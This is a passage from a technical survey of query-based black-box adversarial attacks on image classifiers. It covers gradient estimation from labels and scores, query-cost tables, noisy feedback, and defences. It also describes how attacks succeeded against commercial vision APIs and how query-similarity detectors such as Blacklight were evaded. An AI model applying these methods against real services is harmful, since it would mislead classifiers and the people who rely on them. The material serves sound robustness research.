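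The attacker then steps along the estimated direction, halving the step until the image has the wrong label, and bisects towards the original again. This usually finds a boundary point closer to the original. Progress stops when the line from the original to that point meets the boundary at a right angle, because no small move along the boundary then shortens the distance.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that, if the boundary is smooth and the attacker knows the true gradient, the procedure converges to a point where the boundary is at right angles to the line from the original image. For the version that uses only labels, they prove that the average estimate approaches the gradient's direction as the shifts shrink. Neither result guarantees the closest adversarial image, since several points on the boundary can meet the right-angle condition. In practice, using the failed steps greatly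 reduced the distance to the original image. After 1,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the median distance was 0.56, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack.

### Turning the label into a distance

Ray search replaces the label with a number that changes gradually. From the original image $x$, the attacker picks a direction $\theta$ and measures how far the image must move along it before the label becomes wrong:

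$$g(\theta)=\inf\left\{\lambda>0:\ x+\lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\ \text{has the wrong label}\right\}$$

Turning the direction slightly usually changes this distance slightly, so the attacker can search for the direction with the shortest distance using the same methods as for a score. The OPT attack by Cheng, Le and colleagues does this, estimating slopes by comparing the distances along nearby directions. It even works on gradient-boosted decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. But the attacker needs a separate bisection to measure each distance.

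*Sign-OPT* (2019) avoids most of these bisections. The attacker already knows the distance $g(\theta)$ to the boundary along the current direction. To check whether the boundary is closer along a slightly different direction, the attacker makes a single query at the same distance along the new one. The label there is wrong if the boundary is closer and correct if it is farther away. The attacker repeats this for many random directions, typically 200, and combines the results as in HopSkipJump.

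The attacker loses surprisingly little by recording only closer or further. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, calculate the expected cosine similarity between the Sign-OPT estimate and the true gradient. For $q$ random directions at right angles to each other and $d$ colour values, it is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}}$$

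With 200 directions and the 268,203 colour values of a 299-by-299 image, this is about 0.022. Exact slopes along the same directions would give about 0.027. The attacker loses a fifth of the accuracy but avoids running a bisection for each direction. Even exact slopes would give a poor estimate, because 200 directions cover very little of the space.

This fits an older result about optimization from comparisons. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) proved that a searcher who can only ask which of two points has the lower value converges at the same rate as one who receives noisy values of the function. They also gave an algorithm that is nearly optimal for strongly convex functions, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and proved that neither searcher can match one who receives gradients. Unlike a comparison, which is useful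 anywhere, a label is useful only near a boundary, so ray search gets comparisons out of labels by always querying at the distance where the label is about to change.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) applies ray search to the max norm without estimating a gradient. Every colour value moves up or down by the same amount, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. The attacker starts with all pluses, which brightens the whole image. They then flip the signs in one half of the list, then the other, then in each quarter, and so on, keeping each flip that brings the boundary closer. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two flips at the same distance. If only one gives the wrong label, the attacker keeps it without measuring the exact distance to the boundary in either direction. RayS also found weaknesses in some defences that had withstood seemingly stronger attacks. On some recently proposed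 models, accuracy was as much as 28 percentage points lower under RayS than under PGD, a standard white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that flipping signs in this way can eventually approximate the fast gradient sign method. The guarantee for the simplest version is too weak to explain why the attack works in practice. The bound requires about 15 trillion random sign patterns for an even chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image. The paper's better explanation is that a rough gradient is enough, as in the *Prior Convictions* test. Earlier score-based experiments succeeded more than 70% of the time with the correct signs for only the largest 20% to 30% of gradient values. Flipping whole blocks also helps, since neighbouring pixels tend to need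 the same sign.

### Adding substitute models and momentum

Ray search can also use the gradient of a substitute model. Backpropagation cannot directly differentiate the distance to the substitute's boundary, because that distance comes from a bisection. Ma and colleagues instead find the point where the ray crosses the boundary and compute the gradient of the gap between the substitute's class scores there. They prove that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the distance.

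Giving the substitute's direction the same weight as each random direction would lose most of its benefit. Suppose its cosine similarity with the true gradient is 0.3, far higher than that of any random direction. Under the paper's formula, combining it with 199 random directions at equal weight gives an estimate with a similarity of only about 0.04. Prior-Sign-OPT uses equal weights, while Prior-OPT uses a few extra queries to work out how much weight to give the substitute's direction, as some score-based attacks do.

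*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum to ray search. The attacker keeps a second direction that accumulates earlier steps. To anticipate where the search is heading, the attacker estimates the gradient at a point between this direction and the current one. The basic method is ARS-OPT, and PARS-OPT adds a substitute model. The table gives mean Euclidean distances (smaller is better) from the paper's tests on Inception-v4, an ImageNet classifier, with a single substitute where the method uses one.

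| Method | Addition to Sign-OPT | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | None | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | Substitute, equal weight | 42.40 | 5.84 | 11.66 |
| Prior-OPT | Substitute, measured weight | 18.13 | 4.03 | 19.80 |
| ARS-OPT | Momentum | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| PARS-OPT | Momentum and substitute | 14.02 | 3.82 | 13.67 |
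| ARS-OPT-S | Momentum, random directions from a smaller space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |

Measuring the weight of the substitute's direction helped greatly early in the untargeted attack. In the targeted attack, however, Prior-OPT ended with a larger distance than plain Sign-OPT. One difficulty with targeted attacks is that a ray leading to the target class in the attacked network may lead to another class in the substitute.

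On this network, momentum alone did slightly worse than Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries in the untargeted attack, but it helped in the targeted attack. Against Swin Transformer, a network with a different design, momentum helped in both attacks. Drawing the random directions from a space of 56-by-56-pixel patterns helped more on Inception-v4 than momentum did, and it didn't require a substitute model. ZOO and the bandit attack also benefited from low-resolution patterns.

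Xu and colleagues also prove a faster rate of convergence for an idealised version of their method. Their bound on the gap between the distance found after $T$ rounds and the smallest possible distance shrinks as $1/T^2$, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the distance is a smooth, convex function of the direction, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Real boundaries probably don't satisfy this assumption. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, it settled on two different solutions, although they were about equally far from the original.

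### Finding the first success

All these attacks need an input or a direction that already gives the wrong label. An untargeted attacker can find one easily, since noise or extreme brightness usually works, but a targeted attacker on ImageNet has to reach one particular class out of 1,000.

In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave RayS a target class on ImageNet but no picture from that class to start from. Within 10,000 queries per image, RayS never found a direction that reached the target. Every label it received meant only "not the target", so there was no distance to reduce.

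An attacker who has a picture from the target class can start Boundary Attack or HopSkipJump from it. A search like RayS can use only the signs of the differences between that picture and the original, and the resulting direction may miss the target class. On ImageNet, such directions reached the target class 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions from pictures of other classes. GuidedRay therefore rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to the target picture, turns each version into a list of signs, and tests each list with one query. This found a working direction for 42% of images with one target picture and 75.1% with ten.

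The better start made little difference to untargeted attacks on ImageNet, because finding a start is a serious obstacle only when successful inputs are rare. With 5,000 queries and a max-norm budget of 0.03, RayS succeeded on 93.4% of images and GuidedRay on 93.9%.

An attacker who is guaranteed a starting image may still get a poor one. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump reached a median distance from the original image of 0.84 in untargeted attacks but 10.95 in targeted ones. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright attribute the gap partly to the harder goal and partly to starting from an arbitrary image of the target class, which can leave the search stuck in a poor local minimum.

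One bit per query is therefore enough for an attacker who starts from a success and can choose queries close to the boundary. A policy trained with a pass-or-fail reward has neither advantage on a problem it has never solved, which puts it in the same position as RayS on ImageNet. Once some attempts pass, the training algorithm can compare them with the failures, much as the attacker compares shifted images on both sides of a boundary.

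## How many queries do attacks need, and how often do they fail?

An attacker who accepts any wrong label can usually fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier with a few hundred queries, even when each query returns only a label. Making the classifier output a specific wrong label takes far more queries. Most attacks do not succeed within a few thousand queries against a network that has undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial inputs with their correct labels.

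The table collects published results for ImageNet networks, with perturbation budgets measured in the max norm. Several figures for older attacks come from researchers who reran them. Wang (2022) tested NES, the bandit attack and Square Attack under the same conditions in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*. This is a single-author preprint, but its average of 78 queries for Square Attack on ResNet-50 is close to the 73 that Andriushchenko and colleagues reported. Liu and colleagues reran a range of label-only attacks, including HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA, alongside their own DPAttack. DPAttack starts from noise matched to the image's frequencies and then flips blocks of that noise.

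| Attack | Tested by | Feedback | Network | Goal and budget | Mean queries | Median queries | Success | Query limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (2018) | Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | Inception-v3 | Chosen label, 0.05 | – | 11,550 | 99.2% | 1 million |
| NES (2018) | Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | Inception-v3 | Chosen label, 0.05 | – | 49,624 | 93.6% | Not stated |
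| NES (2018) | Ilyas and colleagues | Top label | Inception-v3 | Chosen label, 0.05 | – | 2.7 million | 90% | Not stated |
| NES (2018) | Wang | All scores | ResNet-50 | Any wrong label, 0.05 | 1,335 | – | 91.3% | 10,000 |
| Bandit attack (2018) | Wang | All scores | ResNet-50 | Any wrong label, 0.05 | 854 | – | 96.6% | 10,000 |
| Square Attack (2019) | Wang | All scores | ResNet-50 | Any wrong label, 0.05 | 78 | – | 100% | 10,000 |
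| HopSkipJump (2019) | Liu and colleagues | Top label | ResNet-50 | Any wrong label, 0.05 | 210 | 149 | 21.0% | 5,000 |
| RayS (2020) | Liu and colleagues | Top label | ResNet-50 | Any wrong label, 0.05 | 522 | 263 | 100% | 5,000 |
| ADBA (2024) | Liu and colleagues | Top label | ResNet-50 | Any wrong label, 0.05 | 249 | 102 | 100% | 5,000 |
| DPAttack (2026) | Liu and colleagues | Top label | ResNet-50 | Any wrong label, 0.05 | 180 | 39 | 100% | 5,000 |
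| RayS (2020) | Yuan and colleagues | Top label | DenseNet-121 | Chosen label, 0.2 | – | – | 0% | 5,000 |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | Yuan and colleagues | Top label | DenseNet-121 | Chosen label, 0.2 | 1,654 | 994 | 35.5% | 5,000 |
| GuidedRay (2026) | Yuan and colleagues | Top label | DenseNet-121 | Chosen label, 0.2 | 1,169 | 645 | 40.2% | 5,000 |

The Boundary Attack and ZOO don't fit in the table because neither has a fixed perturbation budget. Every run of the Boundary Attack ends with a wrong label, so Brendel and colleagues measured how far the final image was from the original after an average of 1.2 million queries. Ilyas and colleagues claim that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO. They did not compare NES with ZOO directly, because ZOO measures perturbations with a different norm.

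### How to read the figures

Mean query counts usually cover only the attacks that succeeded, which can make a poor attack look efficient. Liu and colleagues report nearly equal means for HopSkipJump (164 queries) and ADBA (163) with a limit of 1,000 queries per image, but HopSkipJump fooled the network on 20.5% of images and ADBA on 93.5%. If every failed attack used all 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump needed about 4,000 queries per success and ADBA about 230.

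A median query count doesn't show how many queries the hardest images need. Liu and colleagues also attacked a version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, on photographs from the ObjectNet dataset. With a limit of 40,000 queries, DPAttack fooled it on every image. The median was only 103 queries, but the mean was 1,555 because a few images took far more. A limit of 6,000 queries left 7.5% of the images unsolved. The mean also depends on the limit. With a limit of 100 queries it was 33, because it included only the easier half of the images.

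A success rate therefore means little without its query limit. The 99.2% for NES in the table's first row was measured with a limit of a million queries. The median was 11,550 queries, so with Wang's limit of 10,000 the same attack would have succeeded on fewer than half of the images.

Many label-only papers report the mean distance from the original image after a fixed number of queries. Xu et al. and Ma et al. use Euclidean distance and also count an attack as successful if the distance is below $\sqrt{0.001\,d}$, where $d$ is the number of colour values. This threshold is equivalent to changing every value by about 8 on the 0–255 scale, and it equals 16.4 for a 299-by-299 image. The two measures can rank attacks differently. After 4,000 queries against CLIP, with the same two substitute models, PARS-OPT had a smaller mean distance than Prior-OPT (12.25 against 12.66) but a slightly lower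 success rate (65.1% against 65.6%).

Researchers who rerun other people's attacks are usually promoting a new method, so their results for those attacks deserve some suspicion. In Liu and colleagues' tests, HopSkipJump's success rate hardly rises between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, whereas in Xu and colleagues' Euclidean tests its distance falls from 44.5 to 11.7 between 2,000 and 10,000 queries. Liu and colleagues' settings or their use of the max norm may have suited HopSkipJump badly. In their tests, its success rate even drops from 23.0% to 21.0% when the query limit rises from 3,000 to 5,000. This cannot happen within a single run, so each limit must have had its own run. With only 200 images per test, differences of two or three percentage points are probably noise.

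Reported failure rates can differ even when the person rerunning the attacks has no rival method to promote. On Inception-v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries, Wang found that NES failed on 13.2% of images and the bandit attack on 8.4%, while *Prior Convictions* reports 22.2% and 4.6%. Both papers rank the bandit attack ahead, but the gap is 4.8 percentage points in Wang's test and 17.6 in *Prior Convictions*.

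### What changes the cost

The three targeted NES results give the cleanest comparison of feedback types, because they use the same network, budget and way of choosing targets. The median number of queries rose by a factor of about four when the attack received only the top label and its score, and by another factor of 54 when it received the label without the score.

The attack's settings explain most of this. An attacker who sees all the scores starts from the original image and uses 50 queries for each gradient estimate. An attacker who sees only the top score must start from a picture of the target class, because otherwise that class's score would not appear. The attacker then moves the picture towards the original while keeping the target label. In the published pseudocode, the permitted distance from the original shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of at most 0.001, which takes at least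 450 rounds.

An attacker who sees only labels can make a substitute for a score by adding small random noise to the image 50 times and counting how often the target label comes back. A high count suggests that the image lies well inside the target region. Each gradient estimate uses 50 of these substitute scores, so it takes 2,500 queries. That factor of 50 accounts for nearly all of the difference between the last two results, because the label-only attacker takes about as many steps as the attacker who sees the top score.

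Later label-only attacks avoid this averaging, and for untargeted attacks the gap in queries between label-only and score-based methods has become small. On ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 0.05, Square Attack averaged 78 queries with full scores and DPAttack averaged 180 with labels alone, and both succeeded on every image. The tests used different samples of images, so the ratio is approximate. But DPAttack clearly needed fewer queries than NES, which averaged 1,335 with full scores and failed on 8.7% of images.

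Much of this improvement comes from what the attacker knows before making any queries. On ResNet-50, the median distance to the boundary along DPAttack's starting pattern was 0.069, compared with 0.533 along the uniform brightening that RayS starts from. A version of DPAttack with a fixed block size fooled the network on 37% of images within ten queries. Liu and colleagues chose that block size because it gave the best results, so the 37% figure is somewhat optimistic. The version in the table uses about 15 queries to choose a block size for each image.

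Attacks do much worse when they must produce a particular wrong label. Xu and colleagues found that after 10,000 queries against Inception-v4, Sign-OPT ended at a mean distance of 8.8 when any wrong label counted and 27.5 when the label was chosen in advance. Their best targeted method, ARS-OPT-S, reached 3.9 and 15.4. These tests may understate the difficulty of targeted attacks, because the target was always the next class in ImageNet's numbering, and neighbouring classes are often similar, such as two breeds of dog.

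In an untargeted test by Yuan and colleagues, GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% of ImageNet images with a budget of 0.03. With randomly chosen targets, it succeeded on only 40.2%, although the budget was more than six times as large. Having more classes also makes targeted attacks harder. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. With the same network design, budget and limit of 5,000 queries, GuidedRay's targeted success fell from 81.0% on CIFAR-10 to 30.4% on CIFAR-100. Extra pictures of the target class can replace many queries. On ImageNet, GuidedRay reached 36.2% success after 500 queries with thirty such pictures, nearly as much as after 5,000 queries with one.

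When Liu and colleagues attacked four commercial image-labelling services, doubling the perturbation budget from 0.05 to 0.1 raised ADBA's success rate from 53% to 68% on Google Cloud Vision and from 33% to 56% on Tencent's service. DPAttack's success rate on Tencent's service rose from 75% to 97%, with a median of 17 queries at the larger budget. An untargeted attack on such a service may succeed by causing only a mild error. When Ilyas and colleagues made Cloud Vision label a picture of skiers "dog", the next label it returned was "dog like mammal", and switching between those two labels would hardly count as fooling it.

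**Image size.** This is hard to isolate, because networks for small and large images usually learn from different data. Theory gives two opposing effects. By Ma and colleagues' formula for Sign-OPT, 200 random directions give an expected cosine similarity with the true gradient of about 0.20 on a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image and 0.022 on a 299-by-299 image. Keeping the same accuracy on the larger image would take 87 times as many directions. But the larger image also has more values to change. A step that moves every value by $\epsilon$ has Euclidean length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so the distance it covers along the true gradient is roughly proportional to

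$$\epsilon\sqrt{d}\times\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi d}}=\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi}}$$

where $q$ is the number of directions. The image size cancels out. If the score is nearly linear and the gradients are equally long, a max-norm attack with a given number of queries therefore gains about as much on a large image as on a small one. A fixed Euclidean budget has no such compensation. Wang's results fit a modest effect of size: the same attacks succeeded on nearly every CIFAR-10 image and failed on up to 13.2% of ImageNet images, although the datasets differ in other ways too.

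**Substitute models.** Adding a substitute model helps if it resembles the target. Ma and colleagues added substitutes one at a time in untargeted attacks on Swin Transformer. After 10,000 queries, the mean distance between the original and adversarial images was 9.9 with no substitute and 9.6 with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with a very different design. Adding ConViT, which is partly a transformer, reduced the distance to 4.9, and three more substitutes reduced it to 2.6. When the target was ResNet-101, which is closely related to ResNet-50, adding ResNet-50 alone reduced the distance from 4.8 to 2.2.

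**Adversarial training.** Yuan and colleagues attacked ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with the same budget of 0.03 and a chosen target. After 5,000 queries, GuidedRay's success rate was 81.0% on the ordinary network and 5.7% on the adversarially trained one. The success rate of Bounce, the strongest of the other attacks on the ordinary network, fell from 69.5% to 1.3%. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, gave almost the same results.

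Adversarial training protects less well when the attacker will accept any wrong label. Against an adversarially trained ImageNet network, Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded on about half of the images within 1,000 queries, and RayS succeeded on 44.5%. More queries continue to help a little. GuidedRay's success rate against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network rose from 1.9% after 500 queries to 4.8% after 3,000 and 5.7% after 5,000.

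### How much does an attacker lose without gradients?

On ordinary networks, a black-box attacker with enough queries can succeed almost as often as a white-box attacker. The targeted NES attack with full scores succeeds on 99.2% of images, so it is at most 0.8 percentage points behind the best possible white-box attack on that network and budget. With labels alone, the gap is at most ten points, although Ilyas and colleagues ran that test on only 100 images. For untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, three of the label-only methods in the table leave no gap.

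The median targeted attack with full scores took about 231 steps, each using 50 queries to estimate the gradient. A white-box attacker can compute the exact gradient by backpropagation, which takes roughly as much work as three ordinary runs of the network, so each estimated step takes about 17 times as much computation as an exact one. The ratio for the whole attack is probably higher, since an attacker with exact gradients should need fewer steps.

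An attacker who measures slopes along 25 random directions in an Inception-v3 image gets a very poor estimate of the gradient, with an expected cosine similarity of only about 0.01 to the true gradient. The attack still works because the errors point in different directions at each step and largely cancel, while the small correct part accumulates.

White-box and query attacks are harder to compare on defended networks. The best white-box attack is never worse than the best query attack, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradient and run a query attack. But standard white-box attacks can do worse, as they did in Andriushchenko and colleagues' test on a robust MNIST classifier. A query attack's low success rate can also be hard to interpret. GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The other 94.3% may have no adversarial input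 within the allowed perturbation, or 5,000 queries may have been too few to find one. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a strong white-box attack on the same network or a proof that no such input exists.

### Lower bounds on queries

Theory can show that some kinds of search need many queries. Ma and colleagues use the fact that when an attacker measures slopes along a set of directions, the best gradient estimate is the gradient's projection onto the space those directions span. If the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand, $q$ directions capture on average a fraction $q/d$ of its squared length, where $d$ is the number of colour values in the image. To get a cosine similarity of about 0.5 on a 299-by-299 image, the attacker would need roughly 67,000 slopes, a quarter of $d$.

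An attacker who sees only labels needs at least 150,528 queries to identify an arbitrary pattern of plus and minus signs with certainty for a 224-by-224 image. Such an image has $2^{150{,}528}$ possible patterns, and each answer of "fooled" or "not fooled" at best halves the number that remain.

Patterns with structure need fewer. Liu and colleagues prove a bound for searches that repeatedly halve the image, as RayS does, when the correct signs form $K$ connected blocks $B_1,\dots,B_K$. The expected number of queries needed to recover them grows at least as fast as

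$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log_2\frac{d}{|B_k|}$$

where $|B_k|$ is the number of values in a block. Large blocks are cheap to find. But among the strongest 2% of gradient values in the convolutional networks that Liu and colleagues measured, the sign changes at almost every pixel. Each block then costs about 16 or 17 queries, close to the maximum for an image of that size. They also prove that a search which follows the blocks of a good starting pattern can do better, assuming that the pattern already agrees with the true signs slightly more often than chance.

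These bounds limit how quickly an attacker can recover the gradient or its signs, but attacks can fool a network long before that. DPAttack's median of 39 queries is far below any of the bounds. Square Attack's opening stripes often fool VGG-16-BN on the first query, so no lower bound that holds for every network and every attacker can be higher than one query. A useful lower bound has to assume that the attacker cannot predict where the network's decision boundary lies. The success of stripes and matched noise suggests that attackers can predict a good deal about where it lies for ordinary image classifiers.

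## What happens when the feedback is noisy or queries are costly?

Published query counts are based on the assumptions that the same image always gets the same answer and that every query costs the same. The operator of a service can make either assumption false, and the reward in a training run is often unintentionally noisy.

### How noise raises the number of queries

Suppose a service adds a fresh random number, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, to every score. An attacker who estimates slopes as in ZOO divides the difference between two scores by $2h$, where $h$ is the shift. That difference now contains two independent random numbers with a combined standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so the typical error in the slope is $s/(\sqrt{2}\,h)$. Repeating the measurement and averaging divides the error by the square root of the number of pairs. To reduce it to $a$, the attacker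 needs

$$N=\left(\frac{s}{h\,a}\right)^2$$

queries in total. Doubling the noise quadruples the cost, and so does halving the shift.

To estimate a slope, ZOO shifts one colour value by 0.0001. If the noise is 0.01 (one percentage point of probability) and the true slope is 1, estimating the slope with a typical error of 0.1 takes a million queries for a single colour value, compared with two without noise. About 640 queries are enough if the attacker needs only the slope's sign and accepts being right 60% of the time, as in the *Prior Convictions* test. With a shift of 0.01, one pair of queries gives the right sign 92% of the time.

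Larger shifts cause a different error because the score is curved. For a smooth score, this error is roughly $bh^2$, where $b$ depends on the shape of the curve. If the attacker allows this error to reach $a$, the shift is $\sqrt{a/b}$ and the number of queries becomes $bs^2/a^3$. Halving the error then takes eight times as many queries, instead of four times as many with a fixed shift.

Attacks that change the whole image at once cope better with noise. Moving an Inception-v3 image in a random direction changes all 268,203 colour values, and the score typically changes about 500 times as much (the square root of 268,203) as it would if only one value changed, assuming each value shifts by a similar amount.

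### One evaluation or two

An attacker can also estimate a gradient from single scores. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2005), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, give the example of a company that decides each week how much to spend on each of several advertising channels. At the end of the week it learns its total profit, but it never learns what a different split would have earned that week. Their one-point estimate multiplies a random direction $u$ of length one by the score found there:

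$$\hat g=\frac{d}{\delta}\,f(x+\delta u)\,u$$

Here $d$ is the number of values to adjust and $\delta$ is the length of the shift. As with NES, the average estimate is the gradient of a slightly blurred $f$, but individual estimates can be very inaccurate.

If the three-value image from earlier, with gradient (3, −1, 2), has a score of 50, moving it by 0.1 times (1, −1, 1) raises the score to 50.6. Directions made of ones and minus ones don't need the factor $d$, so the one-point estimate is 50.6/0.1, or 506, times the direction. The opposite move gives a score of 49.4 and an estimate of −494 times the same direction. The two estimates average to 6, the correct slope, but each alone is more than eighty times too large in magnitude. With one-point feedback, the score acts as noise, and a smaller shift makes it worse even if the service adds no noise.

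Flaxman and colleagues measure progress by regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. With gradients, the upper bound on regret over $n$ rounds grows as $\sqrt{n}$. With one function value per round, it grows as $n^{3/4}$ if the loss functions have limited steepness, and as $n^{5/6}$ otherwise. Halving the bound on average regret per round therefore takes four times as many rounds with gradients, and 16 or 64 times as many with single values.

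Two evaluations remove most of this handicap if they share the same randomness. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, write the observed value as $F(\theta;X)$, where $\theta$ is the point and $X$ stands for everything random about the evaluation. The learner sees two points under the same $X$ and computes

$$\hat g=\frac{F(\theta+uZ;X)-F(\theta;X)}{u}\,Z$$

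where $Z$ is a random direction and $u$ is now the size of the shift. If $X$ adds the same amount to both values, the subtraction cancels it exactly. If $X$ also changes the slope, the estimate inherits that change, but the error no longer grows as the shift shrinks. The learner can therefore make the shift as small as the computer's precision permits. Fresh noise on each evaluation doesn't cancel, and the $s/h$ error returns.

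Duchi and colleagues prove that, for convex functions, learning from such pairs converges about $\sqrt{d}$ times more slowly than learning from gradients, so the same guaranteed accuracy takes about $d$ times as many rounds. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Shamir's *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback* (2015) extends the best rate to functions with sharp corners by using two opposite shifts, as NES does. At the tip of a cone, for example, comparing the tip with a shifted point shows a rise in every direction. Comparing two opposite points gives a difference of zero because they have the same height, so the estimate doesn't push the learner away from the minimum.

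Reward training mostly resembles the case with fresh noise. A programmer who controls a simulator can sometimes replay the same random events for two versions of a policy. *Derivative-Free Methods for Policy Optimization* (Malik, Pananjady and colleagues, 2018) analyses feedback with and without such replay for simple linear control systems, and proves that a search using only costs can get as close as desired to the best policy. But replay is often impossible. *Boosting One-Point Derivative-Free Online Optimization via Residual Feedback* (2020) covers control problems in which the rewards or the dynamics change between episodes, so nobody can test two policies under the same conditions. The paper uses the two-point method, which requires such a test, only as a benchmark in simulation. Its own method subtracts the previous episode's value from the current one, and performed almost as well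 as the two-point method in the experiments.

A language model samples its tokens at random, so two rollouts on the same prompt differ even if the weights are identical. A test environment or a human rater can add more randomness. Comparing several responses to one prompt cancels shared effects, such as the prompt's difficulty, but not the randomness in each response. But two rollouts usually differ far more than two slightly altered copies of an image, so the difference in reward can easily exceed the noise.

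### Defences that add noise or round the scores

*Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) added random noise to a classifier's output probabilities and measured how often three attacks succeeded. On 100 ImageNet images, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered the success rate of NES from 100% to 73% and that of the bandit attack from 92% to 58%. Increasing the standard deviation to 0.1 lowered these rates to 2% and 7%. The success rate of ZOO, which changes single input values by tiny amounts, fell from 69% without noise to 0% under the strongest noise.

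Noise of 0.01 hardly affects honest users. If the top class leads the second by five percentage points, the noise reverses their order about once in 5,000 queries. Park and colleagues found no loss of accuracy at this noise level.

An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging repeated queries. Park and colleagues let the ZOO attacker average up to 100 repeats, but the attack still failed in its usual form. However, 100 repeats reduce the noise only tenfold, and the example with a slope of 1 needed hundreds of queries to get the sign right slightly more often than chance. Averaging did let the attack succeed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when Park and colleagues chose step sizes with Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the score. They argue that averaging can never fully correct the estimate, because ZOO uses logarithms and the average logarithm of a noisy number is not the logarithm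 of its average. An attacker can largely avoid this error by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

Larger shifts helped ZOO only slightly against a defended MNIST network and made it much worse against an undefended one. An attacker may do better to ignore the scores. All three attacks in this test are score-based, and noise that leaves the top label unchanged does not affect a label-only attack. Close to the decision boundary, the noise does flip labels, and it flips them more often as the gap between the top two classes narrows, so an attacker can estimate the gap by repeating a query and counting the labels.

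Lee and colleagues mention truncating the scores as an easy defence against score-based attacks. Even the most drastic rounding reveals a label, which is enough for an untargeted attack on an ordinary classifier. Rounding may still help against targeted attacks, for which labels are much less informative.

Operators can also randomize the input, for example by randomly resizing and padding each image before classifying it. Park and colleagues say this defense had limited success because the ZOO attack succeeded on 76% of ImageNet images. However, ZOO succeeded on 69% when they tested it on an undefended network, so these results show no benefit.

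### An agent trained under four kinds of feedback

Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024), in *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether noisy scores would stop an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, to train an agent to fool three classifiers of German traffic signs. The agent changed one pixel of a 32-by-32 image at a time, choosing among eight intensities, and could change up to 32 pixels. It lost one point for each change, gained ten if the classifier mislabeled the image, and lost ten if it ran out of changes.

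The agent saw the original image, the altered image and one of four kinds of feedback from the classifier:

- the top label alone
- the label with its confidence
- the label with every class's confidence
- the label with its true confidence and random confidences for the other classes, which was the defence under test

Agents with more accurate information learned faster at first. But after about a day of training, the success rates under the four kinds of feedback were within one or two percentage points of each other on each classifier.

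| Classifier | Success rate | Mean pixels changed | Sign classes where all true confidences worked best | Where the label alone worked best | Where random confidences worked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | About 74% | 9.1 | 14 of 43 | 5 | 2 |
| DenseNet121 | About 83% | 6.5 | 1 of 43 | 10 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | About 73% | 8.6 | 11 of 43 | 2 | 4 |

Bakos and colleagues emphasise the last column. On one MobileNetV2 class, the agent that saw random confidences succeeded 16 to 17 percentage points more often than the agents that saw true ones, and up to 30 points more often than the agent that saw only labels. They suggest that the agent exploited the randomness as extra information. This is hard to accept, because random numbers drawn independently of the image contain no information about it. The noise may have changed how the agent explored, or the runs may have differed by chance.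 The agent that saw only labels did best on ten DenseNet121 classes, even though the other agents could have ignored the extra numbers. With one random seed and 43 classes per classifier, some large differences are likely to be due to chance.

The convergence is more informative, but it doesn't show that policy-gradient training can overcome a noisy reward. The defence added noise to the confidences, which the agent could observe, but the reward depended only on the label and the number of changes, both of which were exact. The agent therefore learned from noise-free, label-based rewards, on one dataset of small images, with no limit on how visible each altered pixel could be. The success rates cover all of training, including the agents' early failures, so they understate how well the final agents performed.

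### Detecting runs of similar queries

A service can also look for attacks in its query records, without changing its answers. Most query attacks submit hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary customers rarely do. Lee and colleagues describe several systems that search for this pattern. An early one compresses each image to a short code and compares it with earlier queries from the same account, so an attacker can avoid detection by spreading the queries over many accounts. Blacklight addresses this by comparing hashes (short fingerprints) of many small pieces of each image with a database that covers all accounts.

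A detector with a low similarity threshold raises false alarms, because successive frames from a security camera also look alike, but raising the threshold makes evasion easier. The OARS attack tests which random changes get past the detector and adjusts its queries accordingly. Lee and colleagues also evaded Blacklight by modifying the Boundary Attack so that its images stayed close together while their fingerprints differed.

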